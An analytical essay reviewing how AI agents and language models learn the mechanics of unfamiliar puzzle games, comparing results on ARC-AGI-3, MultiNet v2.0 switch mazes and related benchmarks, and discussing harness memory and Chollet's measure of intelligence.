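Forgetting may explain some of the failures from the spring. GPT-5.5 repeatedly changed its interpretation of what kind of game it was playing, as we would expect if it had to interpret the game from scratch at every turn. Forgetting doesn't explain Opus 4.7's errors well, though, because that model stuck to its wrong theories too firmly.

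OpenAI benefits from a higher score, and ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game but stayed at 0% on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that engineering for familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

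OpenAI's two settings contain no information about the games, and ChatGPT uses them too. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allows general settings that every customer can use. Since September, ARC Prize has reported scores for both setups.

### How much the harness explains

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% depended on both the model and the harness, although the title of a press article by Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits only the harness. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially the same memory settings in July and scored only 38.3%, on easier games. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Astra needed the better memory to get from 62.7% to 99.9%.

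ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports how the score changed with the amount of reasoning the model did before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More effort generally helped on the standard harness, apart from occasional dips at "low", but it hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. The most surprising result is in the first row, where the score rose by more than 60 points even though a model set to do no private reasoning should have little of it to keep. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from preserving the rest of the conversation, either in full or in summary, though ARC Prize did not test the two settings separately.

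Better memory also made the tests cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 per game, while the best run on the standard harness cost about $26,100. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### How Astra played

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average it used 51.7% fewer per level. The median includes only people who completed the level.

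ARC Prize had expected AI to keep using more actions than people even after it could finish the games, because it would still need to explore much more. This remains true of brute-force methods, but the best language models follow more of an all-or-nothing pattern. Once a model has worked out the mechanics, it generally needs about as many actions as a person or fewer.

Astra's notes give some idea of what it had worked out. In the game wa30, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything and which way it faces. In s5i5, where coloured mechanisms change length, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", using 8 and 10 to stand for colours. It also listed controls by their effects, for example "rotate=(49,18)" for the cell that turns a mechanism when clicked.

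That last note is a stored affordance. Like a planning operator, it pairs an action with its effect, but it omits the preconditions. Astra invented the notation during the game, whereas SPOTTER and similar agents start with a vocabulary supplied by their designers. Other models have written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

### Searching without a theory

An agent can also make progress in these games without working out what the objects are for. Rudakov and colleagues showed this in a preview competition in summer 2025, which had three public and three hidden games. Their program uses no language model and does no learning. It keeps a graph of every state it has visited and the actions that connect them.

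First, it simplifies the picture. It divides each frame into single-colour patches, so that in games controlled by clicking it can choose among a few patches instead of 4,096 cells. It ranks the patches by how much they look like buttons or objects. It also hides the status bar, which counts down the remaining steps and would otherwise make the same position look like a new state each time.

The program then follows a simple rule:

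1. If the current state has a promising action it has not tried, try it.
2. Otherwise, take the shortest known route to a state that has one.
3. If there are none left anywhere, move on to less promising actions.

In the corridor, this program would have at most 60 state-action pairs to test. If it could restart after bad pushes, it would certainly escape, but it would not have learned anything about switches that applies to other levels.

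With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, the program solved 19 of the 52 levels. On the hidden games it solved 10, compared with 6 for random play and 5 for an agent that used GPT-4.1 to write code. In eight-hour runs, the program solved a median of 30 levels in all. A bug cut its official result on the hidden games from about 16 levels to 12, which still placed it third by number of levels. The winner, StochasticGoose, completed 18 levels using a network trained to predict which actions would change the picture.

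Rudakov and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on predictable games in which the player can see everything relevant. It also struggles when there are too many states, as in ls20 from the third level onwards. The scoring used since the launch is an even bigger obstacle. If the median person completes a level in 50 actions, an official test stops the agent at 250, long before a search through thousands of actions could succeed.

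### Writing the rules as a program

Searching is much cheaper if the agent can do it in a copy of the game. Several agents use a language model to write that copy. In outline, the agent:

1. saves every frame and every action
2. writes a program that predicts the next frame from the current frame and an action
3. runs the program on the saved history and corrects it wherever the prediction is wrong
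4. searches the program for a way to win, then carries out the plan in the real game.

Only the last step and the original exploration use actions. In the corridor, suppose the agent goes right four times, making the fatal push, and then steps left. The door opens on the third move, when the box reaches the switch, and shuts on the fifth. A program with the rule "the door stays open once something has pressed the switch" reproduces the first four moves but gets the fifth wrong. The rule "the door is open while something is on the switch" reproduces all five. A search of the corrected program finds the seven-move solution, so the agent can restart and escape after 12 moves in total, fewer than our imaginary median person.

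The mistake was useful because it let the agent find out whether the switch holds or latches. If the agent had stopped after three moves, both rules would have matched the record and led to the same seven-move solution. It would have escaped without knowing which rule was right, and could have taken the wrong one to the next level, as Opus 4.7 did in ka59. Testing a program against the record removes only errors that conflict with it, so the agent still has to choose informative experiments.

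ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three such agents from July 2026, all scored on the public games:

| Agent | Method | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | One long conversation per game, with a separate builder that can write and test a model of the rules | 100% | $2,986 |
| Retrodict | Any proposed rule must reproduce the recorded history before the agent acts on it | 99.9% | $654 |
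| baseline1 | Writes and checks a model of the game in Python, then plans with it | 99.0% | $400 |

In the same month, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on these games with the standard harness. The gap is large, but public scores are weak evidence of how well an agent plays unfamiliar games, because developers can study the public games while they build it. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones, on which the same model and harness scored 7.8%.

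Astra wrote programs of this kind by itself when ARC Prize tested it with PRO-LONG, a harness that gives the model a place to run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then another when it learned the rules of combat and a third when it met patrolling guards. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened. Human testers had no such tools, or even a notepad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

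PRO-LONG keeps the whole history in an external log, and the model retrieves only the parts it needs. The log preserves details that a summary might leave out but that may matter later, such as what an object did when the agent first bumped into it. Strands Agents, a developer toolkit that adopted the design, cites research in which PRO-LONG used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens (the fragments of text that models process and companies charge for) than two more specialised harnesses with similar scores.

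### The 2026 competition

Entrants in ARC Prize's competition must run their agents on limited hardware without internet access, which excludes models like Astra that run on a company's servers. Entrants may design a harness for this type of game, but they can't see the games that decide the result.

The competition awarded an interim prize for the leading entries at the end of June. The winner, The Duck, came from the research company Tufa Labs. It used Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model, which played by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize reports that hand-designed tools made The Duck perform worse, and that Tufa Labs credited the gains to better models and to letting the model see images as well as text.

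The second-placed entry, Reki, showed the board to another small model, which chose one to four actions at a time. If clicking on one type of object never had any effect, Reki stopped clicking on that type for the rest of the level. This saves actions, much as ignoring impossible moves helped a planner in the corridor. But it is risky in games where one object unlocks another, because a lock that does nothing now may work once the agent has changed the key. The third-placed entry was similar but could also propose several actions and choose among them, though it did best with this feature switched off.

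ARC Prize announced the final results on 4 December. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and that Yi-Chia Chen's entry, Fields Model, came second. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* reserves for a score of 100%. The winning score is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's on the standard harness, but this doesn't show that the small system is the better player, because the two played different sets of hidden games and Tufa Labs could build its software for the task.

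*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, based on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent tests each idea about the rules with a short batch of actions and records the result in files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts, which remain available after the model's working memory fills up. The list of rejected ideas is a sensible addition, because the model may well retry a theory once the reason for rejecting it is no longer in working memory.

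This entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which entrants see during the contest, so the score is not directly comparable with Tufa Labs' final score. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor. To fit a model with 176 billion parameters onto that processor, Frieder had to remove parts of the network and store many of the remaining numbers in three bits each. After six hours, one version also switched to weights trained further with reinforcement learning, though never on the test games. Frieder credits the result to many such design and training choices rather than to any single one.

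## Diagnosing failure to discover what a switch does

An agent may fail to leave a room because it misread the picture, never found out what the switch does, used things in the wrong order or could not recover from a mistake. Each failure needs a different remedy, but a score for the whole game doesn't distinguish them. In November 2026, a team from Fig, Manifold Research Group, Tufts University and Georgia Tech previewed MultiNet v2.0, a set of mazes meant to tell these failures apart. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* describes how five models played the mazes. None of them, including GPT-6 Astra, which had come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, completed a maze that contained a switch.

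### A familiar mechanism and an unfamiliar one

The mazes are grids of 8 × 8 to 14 × 14 cells. The agent can turn left, turn right, move forward, pick something up, toggle something or choose "done". The MultiNet team can add or remove each type of mechanism while keeping the pictures, controls and scoring the same. The main comparison is between two types:

- *Key and door.* The agent picks up a key while standing on it, then toggles the door from the next cell. The key has the same colour as its door.
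- *Switch and gate.* The agent toggles a switch while standing on it, and a gate elsewhere in the maze opens. The switch looks like a circle on a tile, which gives no hint of what it does.

Doors and gates both need a toggle, but models know about keys and doors from their training data. If a model can open doors but not gates, the team argues, it must be failing to find out what the switch does, because opening doors shows that it can see the maze, move around it and use the controls.

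These are latching switches, so the agent doesn't need a box and the puzzle is easier than the corridor. *Multinet-v2.0 Interfaces*, an earlier guide to the project's code, also lists holding switches and pushable blocks, so the same software could presumably run the box puzzle.

Some mazes combine mechanisms, for example by putting a switch behind a locked door. Others contain distractors, such as keys that fit nothing. The team checked whether each maze could still be solved with a mechanism removed, just as we checked whether the corridor requires its box. The team also made sure that no single distractor could make a maze unsolvable.

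### Measuring how far an agent got

Agents rarely finish these mazes, so the team also measures partial progress. A program searches through every combination of the agent's position, direction and inventory with the state of the doors and gates. From any situation, it can give d, the smallest number of actions needed to reach the goal. The agent's progress is

p = 1 − d(end) / d(start)

For example, the agent might start in cell 1 of a six-cell corridor, facing right. The switch is in cell 3, the gate in cell 5 and the goal in cell 6. The shortest solution takes six actions: forward twice, toggle, then forward three times.

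| Where the agent stops | Actions still needed | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 0 |
| On the switch, before toggling it | 4 | 0.33 |
| On the switch, after toggling it | 3 | 0.5 |
| In cell 4, facing the shut gate | 9 | −0.5 |
| At the goal | 0 | 1 |

The agent in cell 4 is two cells from the goal, but it has to turn round, go back to the switch, toggle it, turn round again and walk three cells. Each about-turn takes two actions. A measure based on distance alone would give this agent 0.6.

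An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, uses three times the minimum number of actions, or stalls. The paper defines a stall as 30 steps with no change in the agent's position, its inventory or the mechanisms. But Astra's last 30 steps before a stall typically covered seven cells, so the program evidently also counts revisiting cells as stalling. Agents may therefore have had less time to experiment than they would under the stated rule.

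### Results on 50 mazes

Each model played the same 50 mazes once. Fifteen had no switch, and 35 had a switch and gate.

| Model | Solved without a switch (of 15) | Solved with a switch (of 35) | Average progress | Forward moves that hit a wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 | 82% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 52% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 0 | 0.34 | 2% |
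| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 0.45 | 7% |

The two newer models, Astra and Opus 5.5, navigate much better. The three older models solved no maze that needed more than 45 actions, while Astra solved mazes that needed up to 85 and Opus 5.5 up to 89. The length of the shortest solution accounted for 21% of the variation in Opus 4.8's progress, but only 2% of Astra's and less than 1% of Opus 5.5's.

Switches still stopped Astra and Opus 5.5. If each had done as well on the switch mazes as on the others, Astra would have solved about 26 of the 35 and Opus 5.5 about 16. The extra length of the switch mazes doesn't explain the difference, because among mazes of equal length, a switch and gate lowered progress by 0.57 for Astra and 0.38 for Opus 5.5. The drop was only 0.07 to 0.22 for the older models, which made little progress even without a switch.

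### What the models did at the switch

The older models hardly experimented, using the toggle action only 132 times in 150 episodes. Fifteen toggles opened a door, two flipped a switch and 115 did nothing. The paper also gives these figures as totals for the 105 episodes with switches, which can't be right, because the models opened doors in some of the mazes without switches. In 38 of those 105 episodes, the agent stood on a working switch, where a single toggle would have opened the gate.

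These models also got stuck in different ways. Opus 4.8 kept walking into walls, Kimi K2.6 kept returning to places it had already been, and Qwen 3.6-27B spent more and more of its actions turning. Opus 4.8 wrote a median of 579 tokens of reasoning after a move that made progress but only 234 after a move that changed nothing, even though it then had more reason to reconsider.

GPT-6 Astra tried to pick up the switches 63 times but never toggled one while standing on it. It also tried to toggle gates 66 times, as if they were doors. An agent standing on a switch has only two likely actions to try, picking it up and toggling it, so Astra had only toggling left to try. It ended its failed episodes by circling through cells it had already visited.

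Opus 5.5 made similar mistakes. It tried to pick up switches 108 times but tried to toggle one only once, and it tried to toggle gates from the next cell 199 times without effect. Both models seem to have mistaken the switch for an item and the gate for a door. This is a little like functional fixedness, although here the models applied a familiar use to an unfamiliar object.

Opus 5.5 also had trouble with keys. In these mazes, an agent must stand on a key to pick it up, but Opus 5.5 tried to pick one up from an adjacent cell 570 times and while standing on it only seven times. All eight of its failures in mazes without switches ended with it repeating the attempt from an adjacent cell. It was following the rule in MiniGrid, the widely used software on which MultiNet builds, where an agent picks up the object in front of it. The earlier code guide gives the same rule.

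### Was discovery the obstacle?

The MultiNet team concludes that the main limit on these models is still their difficulty discovering what objects do. The agents clearly did not discover how the switch works, but the experiment leaves several possible explanations.

The comparison between the two mechanisms is uninformative for Opus 5.5 because the model couldn't reliably handle keys either. The controls are also less alike than the design implies. An agent can toggle a door from the next cell but a switch only from the switch's own cell, so an agent that has learned to open doors has some reason to toggle a switch from the wrong place.

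Astra's results are better evidence for the team's conclusion. Opus 5.5 got stuck on keys in eight of the 15 mazes without switches, so at least eight of those mazes contained keys. Astra solved 11 of the 15, which must have included at least four with keys. Astra could therefore handle the familiar mechanism, and it noticed the switches and tried to use them.

The image-only input is a larger problem. Before the main test, the team tried 12 versions of the set-up on 15 other mazes, using the three older models. Each version changed one thing, and the models played 45 episodes of each. The table shows how many episodes they solved in three of the versions.

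| | Mechanisms not explained | Mechanisms explained |
|---|---|---|
| Image with a text description of the current state | 27 | 25 |
| Image only | 5 | Not tried |

Removing the text description hurt performance more than any other change. The team still used image-only input for the main test because it wanted agents to work out what an action does by comparing pictures. But an agent that misreads the pictures may not notice that a gate has opened, and the fall from 27 to 5 suggests that the older models often misread them. Astra and Opus 5.5 rarely hit walls, so they presumably see the mazes better, though these trials did not include them.

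Explaining the mechanisms to the models did not help, which is surprising if discovery was the obstacle. But this result is evidence about switches only if the 15 trial mazes contained them, which the paper doesn't specify. If they did, telling the models the rule made no noticeable difference, so something else was holding them back.

The team never tried explanations with image-only input. Rerunning Astra on the 35 switch mazes, with one added sentence about how to use a switch, would do much to show why it failed. If it then solved most of them, the obstacle was discovering what a switch does. If it still solved none, it must have trouble reading the pictures or carrying out the plan.

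The harness may also have made discovery harder by keeping little history. Each decision was a separate request containing the current picture, the previous three, the actions taken at those steps and a list of past mechanism events. If that list left out actions that had no effect, an agent would have lost all record of a failed attempt within a few steps. In 472 of 2,599 requests, Opus 5.5 received exactly the same input as on the previous step, so it had no new information on which to base a different action.

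In the trials, removing the three earlier pictures cut the number of solved mazes from 27 to 14, so more history might help. The format also matters, since presenting three turns as a running conversation lowered the number to 15. The team did not test a longer record and acknowledges that it can't tell a failure of inference from a lack of context.

Both newer models can learn from feedback in other settings. In *Learn2Play Bench*, where agents play the same games repeatedly, Opus 5.5 had the highest peak and average scores, and Astra came next among the models listed with the same harness. Both improved across episodes. The stronger models generally used feedback to adjust their decisions, while weaker ones sometimes repeated actions that no longer worked.

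MultiNet also tests only one unfamiliar mechanism, so the switch's appearance could be part of the problem. A lever might have prompted more toggles than the circle did. The paper has no results from people, who might also need a few attempts to learn that they must stand on the circle and toggle it.

### Testing knowledge of the rules directly

Evaluators using MultiNet have to infer what an agent knows from what it does on the way to a goal. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) separates learning the rules from using them. In its method, WorldTest, an agent first explores with no goal or reward. The agent can restart at any time and decides when it has learned enough. It then takes a test in an altered version of the same world.

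AutumnBench applies this method to 43 grid worlds, with three tests for each. In a corridor with a switch and a gate, the tests might work like this:

- *Masked-frame prediction.* The agent watches a recording in which someone toggles the switch, but part of the picture is hidden. It chooses what the hidden part looks like at the end from six options.
- *Change detection.* Partway through, the gate starts shutting whenever the agent leaves the switch. The agent has to report when the rule changed.
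- *Planning.* The agent has to make part of the grid match a given picture, such as one with the gate open, and can no longer restart.

An agent that passes the prediction test but fails the planning test probably knows what the switch does but can't use that knowledge. In MultiNet, such an agent would look much the same as one that never understood the switch.

Change detection gives full marks for naming the step when the rule changed, or the step before, and nothing for an earlier guess. A late report earns

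score = 1.377 / (1 − xe⁻ˣ) − 1.178

where x is the reported step divided by the true one. If the rule changes at step 10, reporting step 20 earns 0.71. Even an extremely late report earns about 0.2, so an agent that is unsure should wait.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a version of Qwen3. People did better in every world and on every type of test. However, the comparison favours people, because the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. The researchers used the 80th percentile because many online participants put in little effort.

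The difference in how people and models explored is more useful for diagnosis. People restarted at least once in every world, while Claude 4 Sonnet did not restart in 31 of the 43. After restarting, people also repeated much of their earlier sequence of actions. The overlap averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models, where 1 means the same sequence.

Repeating a sequence of actions with one change is a good way to run an experiment. In the original corridor, an agent could push the box onto the switch, restart, and then push it one cell farther to see what the extra push does. People also used "do nothing" more often, which shows how the world changes when the agent doesn't act. Warrier and colleagues found that people who explored this way also did better, but acknowledge that they haven't shown that restarting causes people to learn more.

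Models in AutumnBench sometimes noticed that a test contradicted a rule they had inferred, then answered according to the old rule anyway. Astra's repeated attempts to pick up switches look like a similar failure to revise a wrong idea. But all five AutumnBench models date from 2025, so we can't tell from their results how common the problem is now. Average scores rose steadily with the cost of the model in 25 of the worlds but not in the other 18, so spending more didn't reliably fix the problem either.

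### Choosing an object from its description

A model that recognises a key can draw on what people have written about keys. In *What Can You Do with a Rock?* (2017), Fulda, Ricks and colleagues drew this kind of knowledge from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in Wikipedia. Subtracting the numbers for "song" from those for "sing" gives a rough direction from a noun to a suitable verb. Adding that direction to "sword" should lead to verbs for things people do with swords.

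In text adventure games, this method helped a learning agent avoid pointless commands and usually improved its performance. But it relies on the object having a name, and it favours uses that people often write about. It would not help with an unlabelled circle on a tile, and it would probably miss a rare use for a familiar object.

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find such rare uses when they don't have to interpret a picture or explore. The model reads a description of a household problem and several objects, including the material, shape and condition of each part. It has to choose an object and a part and explain how to use them. For example, it might choose the hard, sharp tip of a key to open a sealed box when there is no knife.

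GPT-5.2 described about 3,800 objects and listed 157,000 possible uses for their parts. It then worked backwards from selected uses to write 14,000 problems.

| Model | Correct object | Correct object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% |
| Average of all ten models | 51.5% | 19.1% |

Models did better with common uses than rare ones. They also did better when the other objects had uses similar to the correct one's, perhaps because several sharp objects in the list are a clue that the problem requires something sharp. Telling the models to reason through each object's properties made little difference.

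The low scores for choosing a part may overstate the models' difficulties, because GPT-5.2 decided where one part ends and another begins, and a different part of the right object might sometimes work just as well. Another model judged the intended solution better than the wrong answers more than 95% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the answer key is fair, because that model had seen the reasons for preferring the intended solution.

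A second version of the test restores some exploration by making the model ask for each object's description instead of giving it all of them at once. On a sample of 1,400 problems, Qwen3-32B's score for choosing the right object and part fell from 24.9% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 14.2% to 8.3%. When GPT-5.2 chose the wrong object, it had looked at the right one only 8.3% of the time. Qian and colleagues conclude that models settle on an idea before collecting enough evidence, which is close to what Warrier and colleagues saw in grid worlds. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2, so these scores do not represent the best current models.

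### Many kinds of agent on the same tasks

The tests so far involve language models, so they can't show how their failures compare with those of other agents. Berseth and colleagues (2026), in *Agentick*, compare language models with reinforcement learning agents on 37 types of grid-world task. The layouts vary, but every agent faces the same set. Its score on each task is

score = (agent's return − random return) / (reference return − random return)

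Here the reference is a program written to solve that task. If random play earns 0.1, the reference 0.9 and the agent 0.5, the agent's score is 0.5.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 250,000 of the reference programs' actions | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.309 |
| PPO, trained separately on each task and difficulty level | 0.287 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without that training but told to reason first | 0.228 |
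| Qwen3.5-4B, without that training or reasoning | 0.023 |

The agent with the best average score learned by copying programs with the rules built in, so its score is not evidence of discovery. This agent led in navigation, planning, reasoning and memory. But in the category that tests adaptation to new rules and conditions, GPT-5 mini led without any training on these tasks, scoring 0.437 to the copying agent's 0.350. PPO did best in tasks with several agents.

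Two of the tasks seem directly relevant to the failure in MultiNet. The agent has to discover which combinations of scrolls work in "ToolUse", and operate switches that depend on one another in "SwitchCircuit". At the hard level, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each completed ToolUse in at least 96% of attempts but never completed SwitchCircuit.

The harness gave the models only the current observation, with no record of earlier steps, so they had no way to remember a switch's effect once it was no longer visible. SwitchCircuit also requires the agent to operate the switches in a suitable order, so a model could understand every switch and still fail. The zeros therefore don't establish that these models can discover how tools work but not how switches work. Berseth and colleagues also tested only these companies' cheaper models, so the result may not apply to their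 best ones. Repeating the task with a harness that records each switch's effects would show how much of the failure comes from forgetting.

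## What success says about general ability

An agent that finds a new use for an object can't be replaying a stored solution, so it must have learned the use from recent experience. If it can do this with many unfamiliar objects and little experience each time, it learns efficiently. Efficient learning should help with almost any unfamiliar task, which is the argument for treating these puzzles as tests of general ability.

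GPT-6 Astra's results complicate this argument. In one setup, it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come with no explanation of what anything does. But it solved none of MultiNet's 35 switch mazes, where it mainly had to discover that a circle on the floor was a switch.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

The theory behind the argument comes from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which also introduced the first ARC puzzles. Chollet argues that skill at a task known in advance is weak evidence of general ability, because developers can achieve it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He proposes judging a system by how efficiently it turns its knowledge and experience into new skills.

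To make this precise, Chollet measures information by the length of computer programs. Let H(S) be the length of S, the shortest program that solves a task well enough. Let H(S | X) be the length of the shortest program that could produce S with X as a starting point. If X already contains the solution, H(S | X) is close to 0. Three quantities follow, each a share of H(S):

- *Priors*, P, are the part of the solution that the system has before training: (H(S) − H(S | system at the start)) / H(S).
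- *Experience*, E, is the relevant information that the system receives in training, added up step by step. Information that the system has already absorbed doesn't count again.
- *Generalisation difficulty*, GD, is the part that is still missing if we combine the starting system with T, the shortest program that does perfectly in training: H(S | T, system at the start) / H(S).

Each task then contributes

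value of the task × skill × GD / (P + E)

and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks.

If an agent trains only in the corridor, T is a list of seven moves. The same list solves a test in the same corridor, so GD is 0 and success there is no evidence of general ability. If the test levels vary in length and have extra switches, the list needs a lot of rewriting, so GD is high.

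Suppose the shortest program for escaping all these levels is 1,000 bits long. One agent starts with 100 of those bits and gets 300 from training, which is 0.4 of the program. If generalization difficulty (GD) is 0.6, its ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Another agent starts with 800 bits from a built-in rule that boxes hold down switches, and gets 100 more from training, which is 0.9 of the program. GD for this agent is 0.1, so its ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Both agents escape every time, but the first scores over 13 times higher.

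Chollet also shows why the simplest rule that fits past experience may not be the best one. Suppose the point −0.75 on a line is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails if the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly. The agent that walks right until the door opens has the same problem as the short rule when there is an extra switch.

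Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. ARC-AGI-3's action count is a rough measure of experience, but the score doesn't account for priors. When Astra needs half as many actions as a person, it may have learned faster or known more at the start.

Chollet doesn't present this as the one true definition, and he mentions other kinds of efficiency, such as in computation, energy and risk. People still use energy far more efficiently. ARC Prize estimates that a human player's brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, although that price covers much more than electricity.

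In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that intelligence is nothing more than efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. This second, weaker claim is enough for the argument about tools.

### Toys and tasks

Johnston proposed testing machines on unfamiliar objects before Chollet did. *The Toy Box Problem (and a Preliminary Solution)*, from around 2010, describes a hypothetical robot that receives a box of toys it has never seen. After playing with them, the robot has to predict how they will respond to new handling and how other toys of similar shape or material will behave. If someone empties the box onto the floor, the robot must also put the toys back without breaking anything.

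The problem has 16 versions, one for each combination of four environments and four classes of toy. The environments range from a two-dimensional simulation to the real world, and the toys range from simple solids and liquids to electronic devices. The robot sees the toys only through a camera, so it can't look up what type of object each one is.

Johnston noticed that a robot with enough built-in physics might handle the simpler toys by identifying them, without really learning. In Chollet's terms, such a robot would have high priors. The corridor is too artificial to count as even the easiest version of Johnston's problem, which calls for virtual worlds as close as possible to physical ones, with objects that can break or join anywhere. Johnston also left the problem loosely defined, like other benchmarks in commonsense reasoning, to discourage developers from tuning their systems to it,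 but this makes results from different laboratories hard to compare.

In *FraMoTEC*, Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues include the Toy Box Problem among tests that tend to be subjective, human-centred or close to pass-or-fail. They also object that AI researchers usually pick tasks ad hoc, without understanding how they relate. Engineers in other fields often know which features of a task matter and can vary them systematically. Thórisson and colleagues therefore call for a *task theory*, which would let researchers compare tasks, break them into parts, estimate the time and energy they need, and build new ones to specification.

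The prototype assembles tasks from objects, motors, sensors and goals. Changing the goal from crossing a line to stopping between two points turns a car race into a parking task.

They argue that intelligence exists because time and energy are limited, since an agent with unlimited amounts of both would eventually stumble on a solution to anything. The corridor is an exception if the agent can't restart, because even with unlimited time, a random agent wedges the box four times out of five.

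With a complete theory of tasks, we could work out how an ARC-AGI-3 game differs from a MultiNet maze and which differences should matter. For now, we have to compare them feature by feature.

### Puzzles the model may have seen

One objection to Astra's score is that the model may have seen similar puzzles in training. The box puzzle certainly resembles those in Portal, a popular 2007 game in which players put cubes on floor buttons to keep doors open. Astra has finished Portal on its own (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*). The game is long and demanding, but players published its solutions years ago, so the run is poor evidence that Astra can discover what a cube is for.

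Chollet anticipated the problem and proposed that a fair test should assume only the knowledge people are born with. This probably includes the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes and that some things pursue goals, along with basic ideas about small numbers and simple shapes. Chollet also wrote that such a test should not be used for systems that start with more knowledge, which would exclude all large language models.

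The rule seems too strict, because Chollet's own formula counts only knowledge that is relevant to the task. Knowing that games have controls and goals helps a player start ARC-AGI-3, but the player still has to find out which cell turns which mechanism. Astra wrote down such facts as it played. The hidden games have no published solutions and mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, so memorised answers can't explain the score. Practice on other puzzles could have improved Astra's guesses, though.

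Prior knowledge can also hinder an agent. In MultiNet, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 kept trying to pick up keys using the method that works in MiniGrid. Chollet's formula would reflect this harm only indirectly, if the agent needed more experience or failed.

MultiNet's switches also require knowledge that people aren't born with. Chollet's list of innate assumptions includes the idea that objects don't act on each other at a distance, but a switch that opens a gate across the maze appears to do that. Adults expect a switch to work this way because they have used light switches and doorbells.

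### Credit for the harness

Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a better one, so the harness clearly contributed to the higher score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the higher score.

Chollet's theory defines an intelligent system as having an internal state and a rule for updating that state after each piece of feedback. A language model's weights don't normally change while it plays, so anything it learns about a game has to stay in its conversation or notes. A harness that keeps the conversation therefore adds no knowledge of the game, while deleting it removes part of what the system has learned.

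This fits ARC Prize's comparison of the two setups. In the cases both solved, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the better harness, presumably because it didn't have to work out the same things again. A harness with routines designed for particular games would be different, because those routines would count as priors.

ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to solve the games with the standard harness. That is reasonable, because deciding what to write down is part of learning. The 62.7% is a better measure of how well Astra decides what to write down, and the 99.9% of how well it learns when it doesn't have to decide.

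### One model, two results

The harness also matters when we compare ARC-AGI-3 with MultiNet, but it is only one of several differences.

| | ARC-AGI-3 | MultiNet v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Evidently text, since the standard harness limits the history by characters | Pictures only |
| Memory | The model's own notes, or its preserved reasoning and a summary of older turns | The last three pictures and actions, plus a list of mechanism events |
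| Step limit | Five times the median person's total for the level | Three times the shortest solution, or fewer if the agent stalls |
| Conventions | Avoids familiar symbols | Familiar keys and doors, but the agent must stand on a key or switch to use it |
| Chance to build on a discovery | Later levels reuse earlier mechanics | One attempt at each maze, apparently with no memory of the others |

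Astra solved most of the mazes that had no switches, so it could read much of the picture. It never opened a gate, so it can't have overlooked one opening. But it may have misread what happened when it tried to pick up switches.

Input format can matter a great deal for other models. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on Sokoban. It made no meaningful progress when it received the board as a matrix, so they had to give it the coordinates of the walls, player, box and target instead.

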